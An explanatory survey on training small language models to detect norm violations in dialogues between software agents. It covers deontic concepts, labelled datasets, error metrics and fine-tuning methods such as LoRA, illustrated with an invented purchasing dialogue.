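# Small language models as classifiers of norm violations in agent dialogues

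## What counts as a norm violation between agents, and what a small classifier is

A norm classifier is a model that takes a message or an action, sometimes together with a stated rule, and labels it as a violation or not. The demand for such models comes from the use of software agents, which are programs built around a language model that write messages and call tools to complete a task. People seldom read everything that agents send one another. A large language model could read it all, but a small one costs far less per message, and engineers can train it further on examples of right and wrong conduct. It is less certain how well a small model judges violations after this training. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging single sentences that describe an action, conversations between people, or logs of what one agent did.

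### A dialogue with two violations

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A user has asked a group of agents to order packaging, and a supplier agent has quoted 4,000 euros. In turn 1 (a turn is one message by one speaker), the supplier agent asks the buyer agent what a rival supplier bid. In turn 2, the buyer agent answers that the rival bid 4,200 euros. In turn 3, the supplier agent raises its quote to 4,150 euros, which is still the lowest price on offer. In turn 4, a record-keeping agent, whose job is to keep the user informed, tells the user that the order has been placed and will arrive on Thursday, but does not mention the price.

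Two norms apply: "do not disclose a rival's bid" and "tell the user when the price changes". Turn 1 is context, since neither norm forbids asking. Turn 2 violates the first norm, a prohibition. Turn 3 violates neither norm, but it changes the price, which requires the record-keeping agent to tell the user, and the agent fails to do so. If this omission is visible anywhere, it is in turn 4, though everything in that message is true and harmless. If the agent had added the price in a turn 5, a judge would need to know how soon the agent had to tell the user.

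### Prohibition, obligation and permission

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) treats norms as a community's social rules about how different members may, must or must not behave in different situations. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues say that norms may emerge among software agents or a designer may set them in advance. Norms in this wide sense include shared expectations as well as rules. The same volume cites a template for social norms with four slots: an individual of kind F in group G ought to perform task T in situation C. For example, the record-keeping agent (F) in the purchasing team (G) ought to tell the user the new price (T) when the price changes (C). If the classifier's input leaves out F or C, it can only guess whether an agent has violated the norm.

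An agent breaks a prohibition by doing something forbidden, and an obligation by failing to do something when it is due. A permission leaves an action open, so nobody can break it. Deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with duty and permission, defines all three with one operator, O, where O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the traditional scheme, in which *p* is permissible exactly when ¬O¬*p*, and impermissible exactly when O¬*p*. "Do not disclose a rival's bid" becomes O¬*d*, where *d* stands for disclosure. A violation occurs when *p* is obligatory but false (O*p* ∧ ¬*p*), which is possible because obligation, unlike necessity, does not imply truth.

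Negation can turn an obligation into a prohibition or the reverse, so a rule's label can depend on its wording. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) lists "You should not enter a couple's bedroom without knocking" as a prohibition. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) classes nearly the same rule, knocking before entering a room, as an obligation. For a classifier, it is better to sort norms by whether a violation appears in the record as a forbidden act, which occurs in a particular turn, or as the absence of a required act, which may not correspond to any turn. By that test the knocking rule is a mixture, because the record of a violation contains the entry but no knock.

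Permissions create exceptions to prohibitions. Suppose the buyer agent may disclose the rival's bid to the user who hired it. The sentence "the rival bid 4,200 euros" is then a violation in turn 2 but permitted in a message to the user. No model can distinguish the two cases from the sentence alone.

### Moral norms, conventions and policies

Norms also differ in what makes them binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reviews a well-known test by the psychologist Elliot Turiel. From the 1970s on, Turiel and his collaborators told children short stories about a transgression and asked whether the act was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it or if it happened in another place or at another time. Children judged hitting another child wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and wrong in other schools too. They judged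 wearing pajamas to school wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children made this distinction by age four. Turiel also tied moral wrongs to harm, injustice and the violation of rights. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected to this account, arguing that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral issues.

A stated policy gets its force from someone with authority over the agents, who writes it down. Andrighetto and colleagues describe laws as working the same way, while conventions often pass from one person to another without any text. Norms also differ in how they are enforced. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018), a survey of how to tell whether an individual follows a norm, matches legal norms with administrative penalties and fines, social norms with stigma and loss of reputation, and moral norms with effects on a person's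 own happiness and self-esteem. No classification of norms is generally accepted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the matter as much debated and sets it aside.

Turiel's question about authority sorts the bid rule quite well if we ask whether disclosing a bid would still be wrong if the organiser of the purchase allowed it. In an open auction every bidder hears every bid and nobody objects, so the rule is mainly a policy, though disclosure is also partly a moral matter if the rival bid in confidence. A classifier can learn that hitting people is wrong from any large collection of everyday examples, but it has to be given the rule that this company keeps its bids sealed, because examples teach the conventions of the place they came from.

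### Hand-written rules, and why researchers turned to language models

Computer scientists studied norm violations between programs long before language models could help, in a field called normative multi-agent systems. Designers of these systems must choose early whether to prevent violations or detect them. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a metro barrier, which stops passengers without a ticket, and a train, which passengers can board without one but where an inspector checks tickets. Prevention has limits even for prohibitions, since people can break through barriers. It mostly fails for obligations because nobody can force an autonomous agent to act, so designers must rely on rewards and deterrents, which work only if somebody notices the violation. Dastani and colleagues therefore attribute the need for monitoring to the agents' autonomy.

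To monitor the packaging dialogue in this style, a programmer would first translate each message into a symbolic event, such as disclose(buyer, supplier, rival_bid). When a disclose event occurs, a rule checks whether the item is a rival's bid and the recipient is someone other than the user. If so, it records a violation and applies the sanction. The duty to report a price change also requires memory. In the event calculus, a logic of events and their lasting effects, the price change makes "a report is due" true, and the report makes it false. If it is still true at the deadline, the system records a violation. He and colleagues name the event calculus as one of several mechanisms, along with rule engines, which keep applying if-then rules to known facts, and model checkers, which test a system against statements about time ("after every price change, eventually a report").

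Rules can conflict, for instance if the buyer agent also has instructions to answer suppliers' questions. Programmers can encode the tie-breakers that lawyers use, which give priority to the more specific rule, the one from the higher authority, or the later one. Andrighetto and colleagues warn that punishing violations with a fine may increase their number, because a fine can destroy the moral incentive to comply.

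A great advantage of rule-based systems is that people can inspect them. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that developers can trace the reasoning of a classic rule-based system step by step. But these systems fail on anything their rules don't cover, and adding rules by hand is slow and has never scaled well. In the packaging case, the weak point is translating messages into events. If the buyer agent writes "you have about 200 euros of room before anyone undercuts you", it has revealed the bid, but a rule triggered by a disclose event will not fire unless another component has identified the hint as a disclosure.

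That is the main argument for language models. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, call the older symbolic reasoning brittle and propose models that take norms in ordinary language. Chowdhury and colleagues make the same case two years later, adding that formal logic scales poorly in changing, real-world settings and that someone must first encode every norm by hand. The argument is good, but the 2024 paper proposes a research programme and contains no test. Language models also have a drawback, which is that their knowledge lies in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so after a false alarm there is no faulty line to correct.

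### Small models, encoders, decoders and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. "Small" has no fixed meaning, but a workable definition is a model that needs little enough computation to run on every message, which at present means up to about 15 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which can fit on a single graphics card.

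An encoder model, such as BERT or DeBERTa, processes a whole text at once and represents each word using the words before and after it. A final layer turns these representations into a score for each label, such as 0.83 for violation and 0.17 for no violation. The operator chooses the threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Encoders usually have well under a billion parameters, so they need the least compute of the options.

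A decoder model, such as Llama or Qwen, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from those before it. To use it as a classifier, an engineer puts the message and a question into the prompt and reads the model's next word as the label. The probability of that word can serve as a score, much as with an encoder. A decoder can also write out reasons for its label, which takes more tokens and time.

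Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of labelled examples, adjusting its parameters so that it predicts the right labels more often. For norms, Savarimuthu and colleagues report that these examples usually pair a situation with a moral judgement; in the simplest version, the model learns to classify descriptions of actions as normative or not normative. Bădică and colleagues call fine-tuning the closest thing a language model has to a lasting revision of its beliefs, and a costly one. Savarimuthu and colleagues note that it also fixes the norms the model has learned. If the company switches from sealed to open bids next month, a model fine-tuned on the old rule will keep raising alarms. One remedy is a norm-conditioned input, which states the norm to apply alongside the action, so that a policy change requires a new input but no change to the parameters. A guard model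 is a classifier that learns from a safety policy and screens another model's inputs, outputs or actions.

### Counting errors

He and colleagues supply figures that show why one number is not enough. They generated 80 stories in which members of a family enter rooms and move objects, each 6 to 30 events long, and asked three language models whether each of ten norms was broken. Three people judged every story, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. ChatGPT-4 agreed with it in 86% of cases, which sounds respectable. But it missed 51% of the violations, and it raised a false alarm in 4% of the cases where people saw none. Working back from these percentages gives roughly the following counts for the 800 judgements:

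| | Model answers "violation" | Model answers "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| People see a violation | 78 (true positives) | 82 (false negatives) |
| People see no violation | 26 (false positives) | 614 (true negatives) |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix, and the usual measures are ratios of its cells:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 78 / (78 + 26) = 75%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the model finds: 78 / (78 + 82) = 49%.
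- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm: 26 / (26 + 614) = 4%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.59. It stays low if either of the two is low.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, makes a model look better than it is when most cases contain no violation. On these counts, a program that always answered "no violation" would score 80%. Mixtral, the second model in the study, scored 81%. Llama 2, the only small model of the three at 7 billion parameters, scored 58%. It missed 81% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 32% of the cases without one, so on the same counts about seven in eight of its flags were wrong.

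These results don't settle what a small classifier can do. The models date from 2023, and the researchers gave them instructions but no examples and suggest fine-tuning as a next step. The researchers also counted "cannot be determined" as "no violation", so some of the recorded misses were cases where the model was unsure.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which an operator may not want, and it hides how quickly precision falls when violations are rare. Whether turns or whole dialogues are scored matters just as much. A classifier might flag turns 1 and 2 of the packaging dialogue and pass turns 3 and 4. If each turn is scored separately and the omission is assigned to turn 4, the classifier has one hit, one false alarm and one miss, so precision and recall are both 50%. If the dialogue is scored as a whole, the same output counts as correct because the dialogue contains a violation.

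## The datasets that supply the examples and labels

A fine-tuned classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so what it classifies as a violation depends on the question the labellers answered. For one dataset, they decided whether an act was clearly wrong, and for another, whether a high-school teacher has a duty to give feedback. The older datasets mostly label single actions described in a sentence or short story, while the newer ones label turns in a conversation.

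### Everyday acts and everyday duties

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 English examples in five subsets. The commonsense morality subset, with about 22,000 scenarios, comes closest to what a norm classifier needs. Paid online workers wrote roughly half of these scenarios, each one or two sentences long and in the first person. Each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. The longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed. The label records whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way, so the negative label covers both good and neutral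 acts.

The deontology subset has about 25,000 examples about obligations. One part pairs a role with a supposed responsibility. For example, a high-school teacher should give students feedback but need not cook them dinner. The other part pairs a request, such as "Could you walk my dog now?", with an excuse. The dog having had a walk 30 minutes ago is a good excuse, while the neighbours not walking theirs is a bad one. A model can learn from these examples when a duty exists and when an excuse cancels it, which any monitor of obligations has to know, but it cannot learn to notice that somebody has left a duty undone because the examples don't include broken obligations.

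The other three subsets are further from norm violations. The justice subset has about 27,000 examples, in which the model decides whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable. The virtue subset has 38,000 pairs of a scenario and a character trait, labeled by whether the trait fits the scenario. The utilitarianism subset has about 23,000 pairs of scenarios, and people ranked the two scenarios in each pair by how pleasant they would be.

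After crowd workers wrote examples for the commonsense, deontology and justice subsets, five others relabelled each one, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept those on which at least four agreed. The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment, and labelled acts by the usual case, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes most of the cases on which people disagree, which a filter will meet in use. The researchers set aside about 1,000 Reddit posts with evenly split votes as a separate test. The workers came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When ten workers from India relabelled each short commonsense test item, their majority verdict matched the original in 93.9% of cases, and the researchers suspect that many mismatches came from idioms and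 misunderstandings. *JETHICS* (2025) covers the same five areas in Japanese, with about 78,000 examples.

Many ETHICS items belong to contrast sets, which are groups of near-identical examples where a small edit changes the correct label. In one set, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button that closes it. A model that judges by topic words alone will get one of the two wrong. The ETHICS researchers also built a harder test set by training two small models on repeated splits of the data and keeping the examples on which those models did worst.

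### Rules of thumb and the stories built on them

Maxwell Forbes and colleagues released Social Chemistry 101 in 2020. Unlike ETHICS, which collects cases, it collects norms, in the form of 292,000 rules of thumb such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am". Each rule joins a judgement ("it is rude") to an action. Crowd workers labelled the rules on 12 dimensions, including how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, how much cultural pressure there is to comply, and which moral foundation it involves, such as care or fairness.

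An engineer can turn these rules into training data for a classifier by separating the judgement from each rule and using it as the label for the action. The resulting data is rather one-sided. About 30,000 of the situations behind the rules come from the same Reddit forum as the longer ETHICS scenarios, so they are disputes with at least two sides. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many of these situations have only a few rules, which mostly support one side. The paper adds rules for the other side by replacing judgement words with their opposites.

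Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Stories*, used norms from Social Chemistry 101 as prompts for 12,000 short stories. A crowd worker received three norms, chose one, and wrote six sentences around it, including one action that respects the norm and another that breaks it. Both actions had to achieve what the character wanted, so that the character had a reason to break the norm. The instructions also told workers to avoid loaded words such as "steal" in the actions, because a classifier could otherwise pick out the violations by vocabulary. Experienced workers then checked about 14,000 stories and discarded roughly 2,000. One complete item looks like this:

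| Part of the story | Text |
|---|---|
| Norm (the rule at stake) | It's expected that you'll attend a family member's funeral. |
| Situation (who and where) | Joe's father died and the funeral is set to take place in the morning. |
| Intention (what Joe is after) | Joe wants to remember his father. |
| Action that respects the norm | Joe goes to the funeral with his mother and other family members. |
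| What follows from it | Joe finds moral support through being with his family through a hard time. |
| Action that breaks the norm | Joe sits at home looking at old photographs during the funeral service. |
| What follows from that | Joe's mom doesn't talk to him for a week because he missed the funeral. |

Each story supplies two examples for a classifier, one per action. Emelin and colleagues put the background text first, then a separator, then the action to be judged, and they varied how much background the model received:

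| Background | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Joe goes to the funeral … | No violation |
| None | Joe sits at home … | Violation |
| Norm | Joe goes to the funeral … | No violation |
| Norm | Joe sits at home … | Violation |
| Norm, situation and intention | Joe goes to the funeral … | No violation |
| Norm, situation and intention | Joe sits at home … | Violation |

The second row makes sense as a training example only when the input includes the norm, since there is otherwise nothing wrong with looking at old photographs. This is the argument for norm-conditioned inputs. The researchers also tried adding the consequence, but this almost reveals the label because the writers tended to give violations bad outcomes. Consequences would be of little use in a filter anyway, because a filter has to decide before they occur.

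In the funeral item, Joe breaks an obligation by staying away. A reader can see this only because the writer described what he did instead and mentioned that the service was under way. The equivalent sentence for the packaging dialogue would be "the record-keeping agent announces the delivery date and keeps the new price to itself". No agent would send that message, so the classifier has to work without a narrator's description of what was left out.

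Two other features of Moral Stories limit what a model can learn from it. Every action comes with a norm that applies to it, whereas most messages between agents have nothing to do with most of the norms in force. An engineer could correct this by pairing actions with norms from unrelated stories and labelling these pairs as no violation. The second feature, which is harder to correct, is that 98.5% of the 130 contributors lived in the United States.

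### Chatbot replies and a pool of judgements

The Moral Integrity Corpus, which Caleb Ziems and colleagues published in 2022, applies the rule-of-thumb format to chatbots. It contains about 38,000 exchanges, each a question from Reddit and a chatbot's reply. For each reply, crowd workers wrote a relevant rule of thumb and recorded whether the reply agrees with the rule, how serious a breach would be and how many people would accept the rule. The corpus has about 99,000 distinct rules. Its labels therefore concern the moral assumptions in what a chatbot wrote, which is closer to a message between agents than Joe's photographs are.

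The largest collection is the Commonsense Norm Bank, with about 1.7 million judgements. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI compiled it in 2021 to train Delphi, a model that takes a description of an act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". Most of the judgements come from existing datasets, including Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and the commonsense part of ETHICS, which the researchers converted into a common format.

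The single-action datasets are only partly independent of one another. Moral Stories takes its norms from Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 draw on the same Reddit forum, and the Norm Bank contains parts of all three. A model trained on the Norm Bank that does well on Moral Stories may have already seen the test stories, unless the engineers kept them out of the training data. Even if they did, the result is weak evidence of how well the model handles norms from other sources.

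### Conversations written around a norm

In *NORMDIAL*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) moved the judgement from single acts to individual turns in a dialogue. They started with a list from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that collects language data for research. It gave five Chinese norms for each of ten kinds of social act, such as apologies, requests and condolences. ChatGPT extended the list and wrote American counterparts. Native speakers with at least ten years' experience of the culture then corrected the results, which left 133 Chinese and 134 American norms. For each norm, ChatGPT proposed ten scenarios, expanded them into detailed situations, and wrote dialogues in which two people keep or break the norm. This produced 4,231 dialogues in Chinese and English, with 29,550 turns in total.

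ChatGPT then labelled each turn as adhering to the norm, violating it or not relevant to it, a label that Moral Stories lacks. When annotators checked 200 dialogues in each language, they confirmed only 54% of ChatGPT's violation labels in Chinese and 51% in English. Many of the other turns it had marked as violations only led up to one, like the supplier's question in turn 1 of the packaging dialogue. If the labels in the unchecked dialogues are no better, a small model trained on them will learn to flag violations a turn too early.

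*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ReNoVi, a dataset of 9,258 dialogues about Chinese social norms. Fifteen crowd workers who had passed an exam on the task wrote 512 of them, and ChatGPT wrote the other 8,746. Both worked from scenarios that specified a place, a topic, the relationship between the speakers and the norms to include. The label for each turn gives the type of norm and whether the speaker violates it. Violations also have a rating of high or low impact, a suggested repair and a justification. The crowd workers and ChatGPT each labelled the dialogues they had written.

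Two inspectors reviewed the labels in all the human-written dialogues and in 500 of those written by ChatGPT. Agreement on whether a turn was a violation had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The chief annotator settled the disagreements that remained in 28% of the reviewed dialogues. Even people who knew the culture and had written rules to consult disagreed, so a classifier that appeared to match the final labels perfectly would be surprising and somewhat suspect.

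ChatGPT's dialogues also differ from the human ones in what they contain. Speakers violate a norm in about 28% of the turns that ChatGPT wrote, against 14% of those that people wrote, and criticism takes up more than twice as large a share of the norm labels. (These rates use the separate counts for the two parts, 24,577 and 1,076 violations. The overall total that Zhan and colleagues print, 21,076, is lower than their sum and looks like an error.)

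### Conversations first, norms afterwards

NormDial and ReNoVi start with a norm and illustrate it with a dialogue. Wu and Goldwasser (2026) argue in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that this produces contrived violations, so they reversed the order for their dataset, NormHint. They had ChatGPT invent pairs of characters with ages, personalities and a shared history, put each pair into a plausible conflict, and write a conversation that gradually escalates. A model then listed each violation in the conversation, with the norm, the person who broke it and the offending utterance. NormHint has 1,743 conversations, 23,423 utterances and 5,709 violations. Each conversation also has an alternative version, in which the first offending utterance is worded more mildly and the conversation continues from there.

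There is only weak evidence that this makes the dialogues more natural. GPT-4o rated NormHint 4.13 out of 5 for naturalness and NormDial 3.9, but it gave only 3.0 to DailyDialog, a set of dialogues that people wrote. Human raters in the NormDial study had given DailyDialog 4.39, about the same as the English part of NormDial. The two studies used different samples, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but I would not rely much on GPT-4o's ranking.

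The reversed order has a clearer advantage for labels, because it can produce subtler violations than an instruction to break a rule would. People checked a sample of the violations and found 82% valid. This check measures only false alarms, since nobody counted the violations the model missed, which remain in the data as turns without a violation.

*MINDS* (Sahu, Som and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the four conversation datasets that consists of recorded talk. It contains 31 two-person sessions, collected to test Norm-RAG, a system that looks up descriptions of norms while it judges a turn. In each session one person spoke only Mandarin or only Spanish and the other answered in English, an arrangement that is unusual in everyday conversation. Eleven annotators, five for the Mandarin sessions and six for the Spanish, labelled turns with a norm, such as the one for requests or criticism,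 and marked whether the speaker adhered to it or violated it. At least one annotator labelled each turn, and two or more reviewed many of them. The published counts add up to 1,820 norm labels, of which 216 (12%) mark violations. Most of the violations are in the Spanish sessions, which leaves only 63 in Mandarin for training a model.

### Size, source and the share of violations

| Dataset | Unit judged | Source of the text | Size | Type of norm |
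|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Scenario, duty, excuse, claim or trait | Crowd workers and Reddit | Over 130,000 examples | Everyday morality and duties |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Action in a rule of thumb | Crowd workers, partly on Reddit posts | 292,000 rules | Morals and conventions |
| Moral Stories | Action, with norm and context | Crowd workers | 12,000 stories | Morals and conventions |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Chatbot reply | Reddit questions and chatbots | 38,000 exchanges | Moral assumptions in replies |
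| Commonsense Norm Bank | Act or statement | Earlier datasets | 1.7 million judgements | Morals and conventions |
| NormDial | Turn | ChatGPT | 4,231 dialogues | Chinese and American manners |
| ReNoVi | Turn | ChatGPT and 15 crowd workers | 9,258 dialogues | Chinese manners |
| NormHint | Turn | Language model | 1,743 dialogues | Norms in personal conflicts |
| MINDS | Turn | Recorded conversations | 31 sessions | Manners across two language pairs |

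The more realistic datasets in this table tend to be smaller and to contain a lower share of violations. Half of the actions in Moral Stories are violations by design. Violations make up roughly a quarter of turns in the dialogues that language models wrote for ReNoVi and NormHint, 14% of turns in ReNoVi's human-written part, and 12% of the labels in MINDS. The share should be lower still in a purchasing system that works properly. A classifier that finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of everything else has a precision of 90% on the balanced data, but 55% when violations make up 12% of cases.

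### AI speakers, tool calls, assigned roles and omitted duties

A language model wrote most of the dialogues in the table, but the speakers are people, such as friends, colleagues, or a parent and child. The norms are also about people, and rules about condolences or compliments are of little use to a buyer agent. The Moral Integrity Corpus is an exception because one speaker is a chatbot, though it answers a person's question and not another agent's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ABHBench* that most moral tests of language models still rely on third-person judgements of human conduct. Their benchmark casts the model as an android in a video game, where it chooses between actions that the researchers have rated for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation. The actor is therefore an artificial agent, but the benchmark has only 63 rated options, far too few to train on.

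None of these datasets contains tool calls. If the buyer agent uses a tool to share a spreadsheet of bids with the supplier and writes "see attached", the violation is in the tool call, not the message. A classifier trained on these datasets would have to infer the disclosure from the tool's name and arguments, without having been trained on any labelled examples of such acts.

The roles in these datasets are mostly social. ReNoVi's scenarios specify the relationship between the speakers, some of NormDial's norms depend on who has the higher status, and NormHint covers more than 20 types of relationship. The role examples in ETHICS are closer to job descriptions, but a model can learn what teachers do from its general training, whereas the operator's instructions define a record-keeping agent's duties.

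Omitted duties are the most awkward gap, because the conversation datasets attach their labels to turns. In NormHint, the model had to cite an utterance as evidence for each violation, and an agent that stayed silent would have left none to cite. Some omissions do fit this scheme. For example, a reply to a compliment that contains no thanks breaches one of NormDial's American norms, and it can be labeled in the turn where the thanks were due. But a duty to report a price change can stay open for several turns while other agents discuss delivery dates, and none of these datasets has a label for a duty that is due but not yet late.

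## How a small model is trained to label norm violations

To turn a labelled dataset into a classifier, an engineer writes each example as text, has the model score it, measures how far the score is from the label, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. After thousands of rounds, the engineer sets the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. Researchers have tried several additions to this procedure, and the three described below all use explanations written by a larger model.

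### What goes into the input

For turn 2 of the packaging dialogue, in which the buyer agent reveals the rival's bid, the training text could take any of these forms:

| Format | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Action alone | The buyer agent tells the supplier agent that the rival bid 4,200 euros. |
| Norm-conditioned | Norm: do not disclose a rival's bid. Action: the buyer agent tells the supplier agent that the rival bid 4,200 euros. |
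| Norm, roles and context | Norm: do not disclose a rival's bid. Sender: buyer agent. Recipient: supplier agent. Previous message: "What did the other supplier bid?" Message: "They bid 4,200 euros." |

If the input contains only the action, the model needs one pass per message, and nobody has to decide in advance which norm applies. But the model can then use only the norms it learned in training. A norm-conditioned input removes this limit, but if 20 norms are in force and the filter checks each one separately, every message takes 20 passes. The engineer can also put all 20 norms into one long input, but then the label "violation" doesn't identify which norm the message broke.

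Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*, object that inputs that include a norm rely on people to find the right one for each action, which is often impractical. Their system, ClarityEthic, includes a model trained on several input formats at once. Each input starts with a prefix, such as "Predict the score with action only:" or "Predict the score with action and norm:", and a third format adds a rationale, a short explanation of why the action is right or wrong. Once trained, the model needs only the action. The objection is weaker for software agents whose operator has already written down the rules.

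Input length is a constraint in every format. Sun and colleagues cap the input at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, which is enough for a single action but not for a long exchange between agents. If truncation removes turn 3, where the price changes, no classifier can tell that turn 4 leaves something out.

### From text to a score

The final layer of an encoder, called the classification head, receives the text as a list of numbers, often about a thousand of them. For each label, the head multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds them up, which gives one total per label. A function called softmax converts the totals *z* into probabilities:

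p(violation) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

Scores of 1.6 for violation and 0 for no violation give probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The head starts with random weights, so its scores are meaningless before training.

A decoder needs no extra layer, because the probability of the label word serves as the score. Suppose the prompt ends with "Does this message break the norm? Answer yes or no:" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.24 and "no" 0.56, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing 0.24 by the sum of the two, 0.80, gives a violation score of 0.30. Each label word should be a single token. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens and may split the probability between them, so the engineer has to check for such variants.

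ClarityEthic uses T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters that combines an encoder with a decoder.

### Loss, class weights and the threshold

The loss measures how wrong a score is. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If turn 2 is a violation and the model gives that label a probability of 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11.

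When violations are rare, a model can achieve a low average loss by giving almost everything a low score. Class weights counter this by multiplying the loss on violations. A weight of 4 raises the loss for the same mistake on turn 2 from 1.20 to 4.82. If one training example in five is a violation, a weight of 4 gives the two classes equal influence overall. Sun and colleagues didn't need class weights because their version of Moral Stories contains 10,999 training actions of each kind.

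The computer then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the violation total is the probability minus one, here −0.7, or −2.8 with the class weight. Confident mistakes therefore change the model more than near misses. Sun and colleagues trained their model on a single graphics card, updating the parameters after every eight examples for at most 10,000 updates, with a learning rate (the factor that sets the step size) of 0.00005.

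After training, the operator has to choose a threshold. If missing a violation is *c* times as bad as raising a false alarm, and the scores are accurate probabilities, the best rule is to flag a message when its score exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). When a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2.

Class weights interfere with this rule because they inflate the scores. If a model is trained with weight *w* on violations, a message with a true probability *p* of being a violation gets a score of about *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). With a weight of 4, a message whose true probability is 0.2 scores 0.5, so the weight alone has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. An engineer who trains with a weight of 4 and also sets the threshold at 0.2 has counted the harm of a missed violation twice, and the filter will flag messages that have only a 6% chance of being violations.

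The scores may not be accurate probabilities. Sun and colleagues give an example in which a woman stays silent about a crime. Their system scores supporting her action at 0.955 and opposing it at 0.995, and the higher score decides. Both would pass almost any threshold. It is safer to set the threshold by trying several values on messages held back from training, with about the same share of violations as the filter will meet in use.

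### LoRA: training a small correction

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, which takes far more memory than running the model. The computer has to store the parameters, the direction of each change, and running averages of past changes. In a common set-up, this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes for full fine-tuning, compared with 14 gigabytes to run.

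Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this by freezing the original parameters and training a small correction to them. Most of a model's parameters are in large matrices. A matrix *W* with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns holds about 4.2 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to *W*. Here *B* is 2,048 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 2,048. For an input *x*, the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*.

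Only *A* and *B* change during training, and together they contain 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, less than 1% of the original matrix. The 8 is called the rank. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but requires training more numbers. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

LoRA need not slow the finished classifier, because the engineer can add *BA* to *W* once and discard the two thin matrices. A company could instead keep the matrices separate, storing one small pair for its sealed-bid purchases and another for open auctions, and switch between them on the same base model. A norm-conditioned input allows the same switching without a separate pair for each setting, provided that the model can apply norms that were not in its training data.

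### Contrastive training on paired actions

ClarityEthic consists of three separate T5-large models. The scorer gives the verdict, and the other two write explanations. The rationale generator produces reasons for and against an action, and the norm generator condenses each reason into a norm. To obtain training data, Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT a norm from Moral Stories, together with the action that follows it and the action that breaks it, and asked for supporting and opposing reasons. The rationale generator learns to write such reasons from the action alone, and the norm generator learns to recover the human-written norm from a reason.

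Contrastive training then refines the two generators, using three actions at a time. In terms of the packaging example, the anchor could be the buyer agent refusing to disclose the rival's bid. The positive is an action that breaks the same norm, so here the agent discloses the bid. The negative respects a different norm, as when the record-keeping agent reports a price change. The generators write a norm for each action, another model converts the norms into vectors, and the loss compares the distances *d* between them:

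loss = max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + α, 0)

The margin α is how much further away the negative must be than the positive, and Sun and colleagues chose values between 0.1 and 0.5. With a margin of 0.3, a positive at a distance of 0.6 and a negative at 0.7, the loss is 0.2, so training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. Once the negative is at a distance of 1.0, the loss is zero and the three actions cause no further change.

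This procedure draws a violation and a compliant action closer together, whereas a violation classifier has to separate them. It makes sense for the generators, which have to recognise which norm is at stake, and Sun and colleagues apply it only to them. The scorer gets no contrastive training.

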